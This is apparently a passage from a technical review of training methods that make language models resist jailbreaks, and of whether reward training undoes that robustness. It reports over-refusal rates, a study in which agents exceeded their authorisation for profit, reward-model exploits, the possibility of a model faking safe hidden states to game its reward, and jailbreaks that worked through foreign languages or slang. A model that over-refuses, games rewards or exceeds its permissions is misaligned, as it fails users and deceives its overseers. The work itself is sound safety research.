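These models became better at distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones, as well as more likely to refuse. On the GCG results, $d'$ rose in Mistral from about 1.1 to 2.2 with ReFAT and to 1.6 with R2D2. In Gemma, ReFAT raised it from 0.9 to 2.4. Training on the same refusals without removing the feature gave little protection, and GCG still succeeded 58% of the time against Mistral and 55% against Gemma.

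The ablation column shows that latent adversarial training barely reduced the model's dependence on its refusal direction, consistent with what Abbas and colleagues found in Llama 2, while ReFAT reduced it a lot. A model that can refuse without its main refusal feature ought to suffer less if later training such as RLHF disturbs that feature, but Yu and colleagues didn't test this.

The attacks that still worked often pushed the model into an unfamiliar language or style, such as Italian or heavy slang. The refusal feature came from ordinary English instructions, so the training may not have covered whatever the model uses to recognise harm in other kinds of text. The over-refusal test is also weak, because the training data included 150 XSTest questions with good answers and the test used 100 other questions from the same collection.

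### Training against many internal attacks at once

ReFAT and targeted latent adversarial training each simulate one kind of failure at a time. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Target-Free Latent Safety Alignment*, argue that this is too narrow, because real jailbreaks also work through role play, code and other languages. Their method learns 64 disturbances together. It adds each one to the activations at layer 10 and records the average change, $c_k$, that it causes at layer 20 across a batch of harmful prompts. It then adjusts the disturbances to maximise the nuclear norm of these changes,

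$$\|C\|_* = \sum_i \sigma_i(C), \qquad C = [c_1, \dots, c_{64}]$$

which is the sum of the matrix's singular values. The norm is large when the changes are both strong and different from one another. If two disturbances both shift the activations by (3, 0), it is about 4.2. If one shifts them by (3, 0) and the other by (0, 3), it is 6.

The model then learns to refuse harmful requests under all the disturbances. On harmless requests, a KL term keeps its output close to the original model's.

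The attack score in the table is a StrongREJECT rating averaged over seven attacks. The rating runs from 0 to 100 and measures how much useful harmful content an answer contains. OR-Bench is a collection of harmless prompts that look harmful. The last column averages several tests of knowledge and reasoning.

| Model and training | Attack score | OR-Bench prompts refused | Academic tests |
|---|---|---|---|
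| Qwen2.5 7B, original | 29.4 | 5.6% | 79.4 |
| with latent adversarial training | 10.2 | 21.5% | 75.1 |
| with ReFAT | 8.9 | 16.7% | 74.0 |
| with target-free training | 4.1 | 12.5% | 76.8 |
| Llama 3 8B, original | 15.7 | 10.0% | 63.9 |
| with latent adversarial training | 6.6 | 38.4% | 61.9 |
| with ReFAT | 7.2 | 29.9% | 61.5 |
| with target-free training | 4.2 | 19.5% | 63.1 |
| Mistral 7B, original | 50.8 | 1.2% | 58.1 |
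| with latent adversarial training | 12.7 | 4.7% | 56.8 |
| with ReFAT | 12.1 | 3.6% | 56.4 |
| with target-free training | 5.3 | 4.2% | 57.3 |

Target-free training beat latent adversarial training on both robustness and over-refusal in all three models, so a better method can achieve the same robustness with less over-refusal. But over-refusal still roughly doubled or more in every model, even though the training data included 1,000 borderline prompts from OR-Bench itself. ReFAT, which had barely increased over-refusal on XSTest, tripled it here.

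The largest improvement came on CodeChameleon, an attack that hides the request in a coding task. The older methods left its score at about 19 to 23, while target-free training lowered it to between 6 and 9. Chen and colleagues do not say whether they generated new attack prompts for each trained model, which Lan and colleagues' results suggest could make a large difference.

They attribute the gain to the diversity of the disturbances. In a separate test on Qwen, training with the 64 most dissimilar of 512 disturbances worked as well as training with all 512, and much better than training with one. A comparison with 64 similar disturbances would be needed to rule out that any 64 are enough.

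### Robustness from personality statements

Le, Williams-King and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Personality Alignment*, trained models for robustness without showing them any harmful requests. They used 66 statements based on personality questionnaires, such as "I choose words with care". The model learned to agree with the 45 desirable ones and disagree with the 21 undesirable ones, while an adversary disturbed its activations to produce the opposite answers. *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits* (2026) uses a similar method.

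Training Llama 3 8B on statements about general traits reduced the success rate of the GCG attack from 27% to 0% and that of the PAIR attack from 25% to 3%. Accuracy on school mathematics fell only from 75.4% to 73.7%. If training on general traits protects a model against requests it has never seen, the features involved must be fairly broad. The content of the statements also seems to matter, because training with the desired answers reversed raised one attack's success rate to 38%, from 26% on the original model.

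Llama 2 7B gained much less, with GCG's success rate falling from 40% to 34%. A version tuned harder for robustness reduced this to 16%, but its score on ordinary requests fell from 0.78 to 0.60. Latent adversarial training stopped nearly every attack on the same model but cut that score to 0.13, so Llama 2 shows a clear trade-off between robustness and helpfulness.

Even the Llama 3 result looks weaker once over-refusal is included. On the hardest 1,000 or so prompts in OR-Bench, which look dangerous but are harmless, the personality-trained model refused 97.3%, compared with 99.6% for the model given latent adversarial training. Le and colleagues describe the personality-trained model as better calibrated, though both refused nearly all of these prompts. It still scored 0.99 on ordinary requests, so a test without borderline prompts would have missed the over-refusal.

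After latent adversarial training, Llama 3's over-refusal rate was 2% in Yu and colleagues' XSTest results, 38% in the OR-Bench results above and 99.6% on OR-Bench's hardest prompts. The training set-ups were not identical, but much of the difference probably comes from the prompts. A claim that a method avoids over-refusal is therefore hard to interpret unless it names the test.

### Adversarial prompts inside preference training

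None of these methods trains on human preferences. Adversarial preference learning does, and it therefore comes closer to RLHF. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Preference Learning for Robust LLM Alignment*, start from the RLHF objective and add an adversary that rewrites each prompt:

$$\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D}}\Big[\min_{x' \in \mathcal{A}(x)} \Big(\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x')}\big[r(x',y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi_\theta(y \mid x')\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x')\big]\Big)\Big]$$

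Here, $\mathcal{A}(x)$ is the set of possible rewrites, and the inner minimum picks the worst one.

In practice, a second language model writes eight versions of each prompt. Each version gets a score for how strongly it tempts the model under training, the defender, towards the rejected answer $y_{\mathrm{dis}}$ and away from the preferred answer $y_{\mathrm{pre}}$:

$$R(x') = \log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{def}}(y_{\mathrm{dis}} \mid x')}{\pi_{\mathrm{def}}(y_{\mathrm{pre}} \mid x')} - \alpha \log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_{\mathrm{dis}} \mid x')}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_{\mathrm{pre}} \mid x')}$$

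If a rewrite makes the rejected answer four times as likely as the preferred one under the defender and twice as likely under the reference model, the score with $\alpha = 0.2$ is about 1.25. The attacker and defender then take turns training with DPO. The attacker learns to write more prompts like the highest-scoring one, and the defender learns to prefer the safe answer to that prompt.

The comparisons came from the harmlessness part of the data that Bai and colleagues had collected. These are the results for Mistral-7B:

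| Measure | Original | DPO | Adversarial preference learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful outputs on held-out prompts | 5.88% | 2.12% | 0.43% |
| Plain harmful requests that succeeded | 56% | 33% | 11% |
| GCG attacks that succeeded | 68% | 59% | 41% |
| XSTest refusal rate | 20% | 29% | 41% |
| MT-Bench | 6.78 | 6.85 | 6.59 |

Harmful outputs fell much more than GCG's success rate did, so the headline result overstates robustness. Even ordinary DPO made the model somewhat harder to attack, whereas the Olmo 3 Instruct models became easier to attack during DPO. The preference data here were entirely about harmlessness, which may explain the difference. In Llama 3, which was already harder to attack, adversarial preference learning reduced GCG's success rate only from 16% to 14%.

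The doubled XSTest refusal rate may include correct refusals of unsafe prompts as well as false refusals, which Wang and colleagues list as a limitation. They describe the test as 250 harmless prompts, but XSTest also contains 200 unsafe ones, and the exact rate of 40.89% matches 184 refusals out of 450 and no whole number out of 250. If the rate covers all 450 prompts, a perfect model would refuse 44%, and some of the increase would be an improvement. This would also explain why the original Llama 3 has a refusal rate of 44% in this study but left only 3% of safe questions unanswered in Yu and colleagues' test.

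The study shows that preference training that includes adversarial prompts can increase robustness. But the researchers trained the model on only one kind of preference and did not test whether the method can also improve helpfulness.

### Rewards for hidden states

CRAFT uses reinforcement learning and includes the model's activations in the reward. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Reasoning Alignment*, wanted to stop reasoning models from working through harmful content before giving a safe final answer. They first trained a small projection that turns the hidden state at the end of the reasoning into a vector $z$, with safe, unsafe and undecided reasoning in separate regions. They then trained the model with GRPO on a weighted sum of three rewards:

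$$R_{\mathrm{latent}} = \alpha\cos(z,\mu_{\mathrm{safe}}) - \beta\cos(z,\mu_{\mathrm{unsafe}}) + \gamma\cos(z,\mu_{\mathrm{rethink}})$$

$$R_{\mathrm{text}} = 2P - 1, \qquad R_{\mathrm{cons}} = 1 - |p_z - P|$$

The vectors $\mu$ are the centres of the three regions, $P$ is the probability that the final answer is safe according to an outside judge, and $p_z$ is the same probability predicted from the hidden state. If an answer looks safe, with $P = 0.95$, but the hidden state gives $p_z = 0.30$, the consistency reward is only 0.35.

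| Measure | R1-distilled Llama 8B | Qwen3-4B-Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Harm score of answers, JailbreakBench | 0.450 → 0.001 | 0.370 → 0.056 |
| Harm score of answers, StrongREJECT with and without attacks | 0.495 → 0.056 | 0.429 → 0.063 |
| Harmful reasoning, JailbreakBench | 0.690 → 0.051 | 0.687 → 0.165 |
| Average on mathematics and coding | 0.437 → 0.481 | 0.569 → 0.602 |

CRAFT's ablations are its most relevant results for the claim about RLHF. Full CRAFT training lowered Qwen's average harm score from 0.524 to 0.099. Without the projection, the hidden-state rewards could not be computed, and the score fell only to 0.423. So rewarding safe text did little by itself, while adding hidden-state rewards lowered the score much further. In this case, reinforcement learning was compatible with safety-relevant features.

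A model might satisfy such a reward without becoming safer, by changing its hidden state so that it looks safe. The paper's theoretical argument assumes that the hidden state can change slightly in this way without changing the output. This did not seem to happen on a large scale, because a separate judge also rated the reasoning text as much less harmful. The training reward and the main test of final answers both used StrongREJECT scores, which risks over-optimisation, but the improvement also appeared on JailbreakBench, which used a different judge, Llama Guard.

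Still, Luo and colleagues acknowledge that they have not fully tested CRAFT against attacks aimed at its hidden-state mechanism. They also noticed that training on safety data alone caused over-refusal, so they added harmless prompts to counter it. However, they reported no over-refusal score, and the model's high mathematics scores don't show how often it refuses harmless requests.

Two other studies support the idea of training representations directly. *Representational alignment yields generalizable safety in language models* (Li, Teng and colleagues, 2026) examined how 23 language models organise moral concepts. The models often failed to separate opposed moral categories, or to distinguish typical from less typical cases within a category. Training on behaviour taught the models the right answers but did not change this structure. Correcting the structure made them more robust to attack.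 *BIRD* copies the structure of a robust model's representations into another model. Its main results are for image classifiers, but it also improved safety in language models when combined with DPO.

The best sign that reinforcement learning can make a model both robust and helpful comes from a different safety problem. In *Shortcuts and Boundaries* (2026), models carried out tasks in which they could gain by exceeding their authorisation. Training on task rewards alone increased both useful authorised work and profitable violations. Adding safety training reduced the violations and kept much of the useful work. When the experimenters widened the permissions, the safety-trained model used them, so it had not just learned to avoid such actions altogether. This is similar to an over-refusal test, which checks whether a model trained to refuse harmful requests also refuses harmless ones, but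 the experiment involved no jailbreaks.

### Robustness training after RLHF

These experiments also address the version of the claim in which RLHF comes first and damages the features that later robustness training needs. Google had already used RLHF on the chat version of Gemma 7B, yet ReFAT cut GCG's success rate against it from 61% to 12% without a noticeable rise in unanswered XSTest questions. RLHF therefore did not prevent robustness training from working on this model. Yu and colleagues did not train a matching model without RLHF, so we don't know whether ReFAT would have worked even better on one.

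None of these studies reversed the order by training its robust model further on a general reward for helpfulness. Adversarial preference learning and CRAFT put robustness into preference or reward training, but those preferences and rewards were mainly about safety. A harder test would be to reward useful answers to ordinary requests in the same run, then test the model on both new attacks and borderline prompts.

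## Ways to keep reward training from undoing robustness

Each of the three explanations suggests a different remedy. If reward training damages safety features, limiting how far those features can change should preserve robustness. If the features remain intact but lose their influence on the output, regularly training the model to refuse may be enough. If the reward favours compliance, developers need to correct it. A remedy's success is some evidence for the explanation behind it, but often weak evidence, because the same remedy can work for more than one reason.

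### Protecting the refusal subspace

*RefusalGuard* (Asif and Mohammadi Amiri, 2026) fine-tunes a safe model while discouraging changes to the activations behind refusal. Before training, the method searches selected layers for a few perpendicular directions that together control refusal. These directions stay fixed throughout training. The paper only outlines this search, but it builds on earlier work in which refusal depended on a cone of directions (all combinations of several directions with non-negative weights) instead of a single one.

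The fine-tuning itself leaves the model's weights frozen. It learns a small edit that changes the hidden state at chosen layers and tokens from $h$ to $\tilde h$. With $P_\ell$ as the projection onto the refusal directions in layer $\ell$, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{task}} + \lambda \sum_{\ell} \mathbb{E}\,\big\|P_\ell(\tilde h_\ell - h_\ell)\big\|_2^2$$

The refusal direction in the earlier toy example is (0.6, 0.8). An edit of (2, 1) moves the activation by 2 along that direction, so the penalty is $4\lambda$. An edit of (2, −1.5) is slightly larger but has no component along the direction, so it incurs no penalty.

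The table shows how the penalty affects Llama 3.1 8B. Drift here is one minus the average cosine of the principal angles between the old and new refusal subspaces. Before fine-tuning, the attack success rate was 7%.

| Penalty strength λ | Drift of the refusal subspace | Attack success rate | Task score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no penalty) | 0.31 | 41% | 0.781 |
| 0.01 | 0.23 | 27% | 0.779 |
| 0.1 | 0.11 | 12% | 0.772 |
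| 0.5 | 0.05 | 7% | 0.749 |

This is fairly good evidence for the damage view, because only the penalty differs between the runs, and drift and attack success both fall as the penalty gets stronger. A control that penalised the same number of random directions would show whether these particular directions matter. The result also fits the view that features lose influence over the output, if the refusal directions help turn recognition of harm into refusal.

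In a harsher test, Asif and Mohammadi Amiri fine-tuned the models on ten harmful examples. After ordinary LoRA, 71% of AdvBench requests to Llama succeeded. RefusalGuard reduced this to 0.9%, but accuracy on school mathematics was 67%, compared with 76% for LoRA. Accuracy fell less relative to LoRA when the training data were harmless medical questions. In that test, RefusalGuard cut AdvBench success from 35% to 4%, and accuracy on the medical questions was 77.5% instead of 79.2%.

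These safety figures probably overstate the benefit. In the test with ten harmful examples, the RefusalGuard model refused 99% of AdvBench requests, yet 21% of its answers were rated at or near the maximum for harm. These numbers can't both be right if refusals are harmless. With LoRA, 67% of answers were rated that harmful, so RefusalGuard still helped, but by much less than the attack success rates imply.

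The safety tests did not measure over-refusal. *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning* (Ruellan and Benavides-Prado, 2026) measured it for SafeLoRA, a related method that projects weight updates onto a subspace linked to safety training. On Llama 3 8B, SafeLoRA lowered attack success after fine-tuning from 38% to 20%, but raised refusals of hard harmless prompts from 11% to 44%. The original model had refused 72% of those prompts, so SafeLoRA partly restored its over-refusal along with its safety. At the same setting, SafeLoRA did not make Mistral 7B safer.

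RefusalGuard has been tested only with supervised fine-tuning. Developers could add a similar penalty to RLHF, much as EPPO adds one for energy loss, but training would then reward the policy for finding compliant answers that avoid the protected directions.

### Rehearsing safe answers

Replay mixes examples of earlier behaviour into new training to help the model retain that behaviour. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado separated two kinds of replay. Replay can train the model on written safe answers, or train it to match the original model's output scores (logits) on those examples, which is called distillation.

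They fine-tuned Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B on three harmless tasks in sequence: writing code, summarising German news and answering science questions. Each task had 5,000 examples. To these they added the same 500 safety examples, of which 350 were harmful requests with refusals and 150 were harmless requests, worded like attacks, with helpful answers. The loss was

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathrm{CE}_{\mathrm{task}} + \beta\,\mathrm{CE}_{\mathrm{replay}} + \alpha\,\mathrm{MSE}\big(f_\theta(X_r),\, Z_r\big)$$

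where CE is the usual loss for imitating written answers, MSE is the mean squared error, $X_r$ are the safety examples and $Z_r$ are the original model's logits on them. Setting $\alpha$ and $\beta$ to 0 or 1 gives four combinations.

The results in the table are averages over three task orders. "Hard" prompts are the most difficult harmless prompts in OR-Bench. The last column compares each model's refusal direction with the original.

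| Model and training | Harmful requests that succeeded | Safe XSTest questions refused | Hard prompts refused | Cosine with original refusal direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, original | 52% | 5% | 13% | 1.00 |
| no replay | 70% | 3% | 4% | 0.74 |
| written answers | 1% | 28% | 66% | 0.72 |
| distillation | 47% | 8% | 18% | 0.98 |
| both | 7% | 17% | 61% | 0.96 |
| Llama, original | 6% | 5% | 72% | 1.00 |
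| no replay | 38% | 4% | 11% | 0.89 |
| written answers | 1% | 25% | 77% | 0.83 |
| distillation | 5% | 5% | 75% | 1.00 |
| both | 1% | 11% | 72% | 0.99 |

Replaying 500 examples, about 9% of the training data for each task, was enough to prevent the loss of safety. Fewer might also work, since the researchers did not vary the number. On Mistral, in two task orders, splitting the examples evenly between harmful and harmless lowered refusals of hard prompts by 11 to 15 points but raised attack success by 1 to 6 points. Scores on the three tasks were about the same with and without replay, so they did not reflect the rise in over-refusal.

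Replaying written answers made both models safest, but also most likely to refuse harmless requests. Distillation kept them close to their original behaviour, which was useful for Llama but left Mistral answering nearly half of the harmful requests. When the two methods were combined, $d'$, which measures how well a model tells harmful prompts from harmless ones, ended at or above its original value for both models on both sets of harmless prompts.

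Without replay, the same calculation gives a fall in Llama's $d'$ from about 3.2 to 2.1 with XSTest as the harmless set, but a rise from about 1.0 to 1.5 with the hard prompts. The choice of harmless prompts therefore determines whether fine-tuning appears to have damaged the model's ability to recognise harm or mainly made it more willing to answer.

Changes in the refusal direction do not fit a simple version of the damage view. In Mistral, the direction turned about as far with replayed answers as without replay, but the model trained without replay answered 70% of harmful requests and the one trained with replayed answers answered 1%. Preserving the direction is therefore not necessary for safe behaviour. Nor is it sufficient, because distillation preserved Mistral's direction but left much of its harmful compliance in place.

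An ablation test on Llama suggests that replaying written answers changed how the model refuses. Removing each model's own refusal direction eliminated 69% of refusals in the original model and 71% in the distilled model, but only 6% in the model trained on written answers. Refusal may have moved to a different layer or direction, or spread over several. The researchers tested only one direction in one layer, so they could not tell which.

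This makes the success of replay hard to interpret. Llama seems to have learned another way to refuse from the written answers. If replay had worked by keeping an old connection in use, refusal should still have depended on the old direction, as it did after distillation. The same doubt applies to the attempts to reactivate hidden safety features.

Distillation resembles the usual KL penalty in RLHF, but it compares the two models on prompts chosen for safety rather than on the training prompts. This may be why distillation worked here when KL-regularised tuning on ordinary tasks had not protected models from jailbreaks. Developers could do the same in RLHF by also computing the penalty on harmful prompts. However, the replay experiments involved no reward, and Ruellan and Benavides-Prado acknowledge that their fixed, direct requests do not establish robustness to adaptive attacks.

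### Making reward models harder to exploit

Adversarial training can also make a reward model harder to exploit. This reduces over-optimisation, but it does not necessarily make the policy harder to jailbreak.

Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, introduced a method called Adv-RM. They use reinforcement learning to train an attacker that writes answers on which two reward models disagree. If $R_1$ is the model under attack, $R_2$ is the other one and $T(x)$ is the average score of ordinary answers to the prompt, the attacker's reward is

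$$R_{\mathrm{adv}}(x,y) = \begin{cases} R_1(x,y) - \lambda R_2(x,y) & \text{if } R_1(x,y) > T(x) \\ R_1(x,y) - C & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The constant $C$ is chosen so that the reward is always lower in the second case. With $\lambda = 10$, the attacker receives a reward of 21 for an above-average answer that scores 1 with the first model and −2 with the second.

The attacks showed that one leading reward model gave high scores to answers that only repeated the prompt, another to long answers with gibberish in the middle, and a third to answers without punctuation. Human judges confirmed that the attacks had worked on the three models in 100%, 83% and 79% of cases.

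Bukharin and colleagues repaired a reward model by adding about 1,000 pairs to its training data, each with an ordinary answer marked as preferred and an attack marked as rejected. After two rounds, the attack no longer worked. RLHF with the repaired model kept improving the policy for two to three times as many steps as before, using about three times as much compute. But the reward model got no better at judging which answers are safe; its accuracy on the safety part of RewardBench, a standard test, stayed at about 85%.

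Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, study reward models alongside the models that rank search results, because both score texts. Their attacks edit a rejected answer until it outscores the preferred one. They trained reward models against several attacks at once, including typos, gradient-guided token swaps, small changes to the input embeddings and inserted sentences. After this training, the gradient-guided attack, a relative of GCG, succeeded 65% of the time, down from 95%. Attacks that swapped in plausible words still succeeded 97% of the time, although they needed more edits.

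In RLHF with Llama 3.1 8B, policies trained against these hardened reward models stayed closer to the reference model than policies trained against the standard reward model. A language model judge also preferred their answers, by 46% to 40% in one comparison. Tamber and colleagues compared the quality of the policies' answers, so their results show better resistance to reward exploitation but don't show whether the policies resist jailbreaks better.

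Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025) propose batch-wise sum-to-zero regularisation in *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*. They trace over-optimisation mainly to excessive spread in the norms (lengths) of the reward model's hidden states. A reward model typically computes its score as $r = w^\top h$, where $h$ is the last hidden state and $w$ is a fixed weight vector. This equals $\|w\|\,\|h\|\cos\theta$, where $\theta$ is the angle between the two vectors, so an unusually long hidden state can produce an extreme reward even if its direction is ordinary.

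The standard Bradley–Terry loss does little to prevent extreme rewards, because it depends only on the difference between two rewards. Adding a term to the loss can discourage them by pushing the rewards in each training batch to sum to zero. For example, rewards of 2, −1, 1 and −2 sum to zero, but replacing the 2 with an outlier of 9 raises the sum to 7 and incurs a penalty. In RLHF with 8-billion-parameter reward models, this method raised the win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of general helpfulness, by 7% and made answers 40% shorter.

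This result links over-optimisation to an internal feature of the reward model. It is a reason to expect fewer bad rewards, but only weak evidence about whether the policy's refusal features survive training. If the reward model accurately reflects a preference for compliance, making the model harder to exploit will not remove that preference.

### Repairing the reward model first and the policy second

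*ARES* (Liang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) measures whether the policy resists adversarial prompts. Its system uses a language model to write harmful requests made to look legitimate, each combining a topic, a persona, a goal and a tactic. In one example, a forensics expert asks for instructions on faking a video for a courtroom demonstration. The system also writes a safe and a harmful answer to each request, so it can test the policy and the reward model separately.

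Sometimes only the policy fails, by giving a harmful answer that the reward model scores low, or only the reward model fails, by giving a high score to a harmful answer that the policy would not have produced. The worst case is when both fail, because RLHF would then reinforce the harmful answer. The system more often chooses ingredients that have worked before, so it increasingly concentrates on these weaknesses.

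Liang and colleagues retrain the reward model on the cases it misjudged, then train the policy against it with reinforcement learning. Both steps include ordinary helpfulness data and harmless requests that look harmful. They used Qwen3-1.7B as the policy and a 4-billion-parameter reward model. The first two rows of the table show the share of answers that a judge model rated completely safe.

| Measure | Original model | After helpfulness RLHF | General safety data, both repaired | ARES data, policy only | ARES data, both repaired |
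|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StrongREJECT, safe answers | 76% | 79% | 94% | 94% | 97% |
| *HarmBench*, safe answers | 66% | 75% | 88% | 86% | 95% |
| Safe XSTest questions refused | 11% | 7% | 9% | 9% | 10% |
| School mathematics | 82% | 80% | 77% | 81% | 82% |

Repairing the reward model as well as the policy raised the *HarmBench* score from 86% to 95%. The full method used 4,000 examples and the policy-only version 3,000, but the extra data probably doesn't explain the gain, because the full method already reached 91% with 2,000. Among these remedies, this one best supports the objectives view, because the policy learned by reinforcement learning in both cases and became safer when the reward was better at identifying harm.

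In the second column, the original model gave more safe answers and fewer mistaken refusals after Liang and colleagues trained it with a learned reward model on general helpfulness data, without an explicit safety objective. So RLHF for helpfulness does not always make a model less safe. However, the original model had no special robustness training for RLHF to undo, and the reward model may already have penalised some harmful answers.

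When the researchers attacked the repaired system again, the share of attempts that exposed a weakness fell from 63.5% to 4.3%. The prompts were new, which made the test harder than replaying old ones, but they came from the same kind of generator that had supplied the training data. The method is not designed to stop optimised suffixes such as those from GCG. Leaving out the harmless examples that look harmful increased over-refusal from 10% to 19% of safe XSTest questions.

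### The order of training stages

Another remedy is to do robustness training last, so that no reward training follows it. Some evidence suggests that order matters even among harmless tasks. In the replay study, Llama's final attack success rate without replay ranged from 20% to 52% depending on the order of the three tasks, and was highest when science questions came last. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado also cite an experiment by Ung and colleagues with one safety task and one ordinary task, where safety declined more when the ordinary task came second.

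Training a reasoning model for safety last can restore its safety but weaken its reasoning, which *ThinkSafe* (2026) describes as a "safety tax". To reduce this loss, *ThinkSafe* has the model write its own safety examples, using a prompt that steers it towards refusing, so that the new training stays close to how the model already reasons. The paper reports a favourable balance between safety and reasoning on Qwen3 and R1-distilled models.

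The type of safety training matters too. *Beyond SFT* (2025) found that supervised safety training of reasoning models improved safety inconsistently and weakened reasoning, while reinforcement learning improved both. This is consistent with the evidence that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than supervised training. The study left adversarial robustness to future work.

Latif and colleagues also restored safety after reasoning training. Their method makes 30 copies of the model with random noise added to the weights, scores each copy's responses, and moves the weights towards the noise that scored best. A second term pulls the weights back towards their starting values. The reward covers the visible reasoning as well as the final answer, and includes credit for helping with harmless requests. Training on only 30 different prompts made VibeThinker-3B produce less unsafe output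 while keeping most of its accuracy in mathematics. However, the study tested only one model, and the same AI judge scored responses in both training and evaluation, so some of the improvement may be specific to that judge.

Published recipes do not agree on the best order:

- *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning, recommends supervised fine-tuning, then DPO for taste and safety, then reinforcement learning on the task. It argues that reinforcement learning will otherwise trade away guardrails for a slightly higher completion rate.
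- *Safety Mid-Training* (2026) teaches safety together with general reasoning before any supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, so that it becomes part of the model's basic abilities.
- *JT-SAFE-V2* (2026), a developer's report on its own model, describes supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning that rewards both safety compliance and the quality of answers.

The first two recipes depend on safety surviving the later reward training, but the claim is that it does not. The Olmo 3 Instruct models followed a similar order, and they became easier to jailbreak mostly during DPO. Putting safety into the final reward, as JT-Safe-V2 does, avoids ending with an unprotected stage, but the result depends on how well that reward detects harm.

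If developers did robustness training last, their own reward training could not undo it. This order would not protect an open model that users later fine-tune, and it would not help if reward training had already damaged the features that robustness training relies on. ReFAT's success on Gemma suggests that such damage is not always serious.
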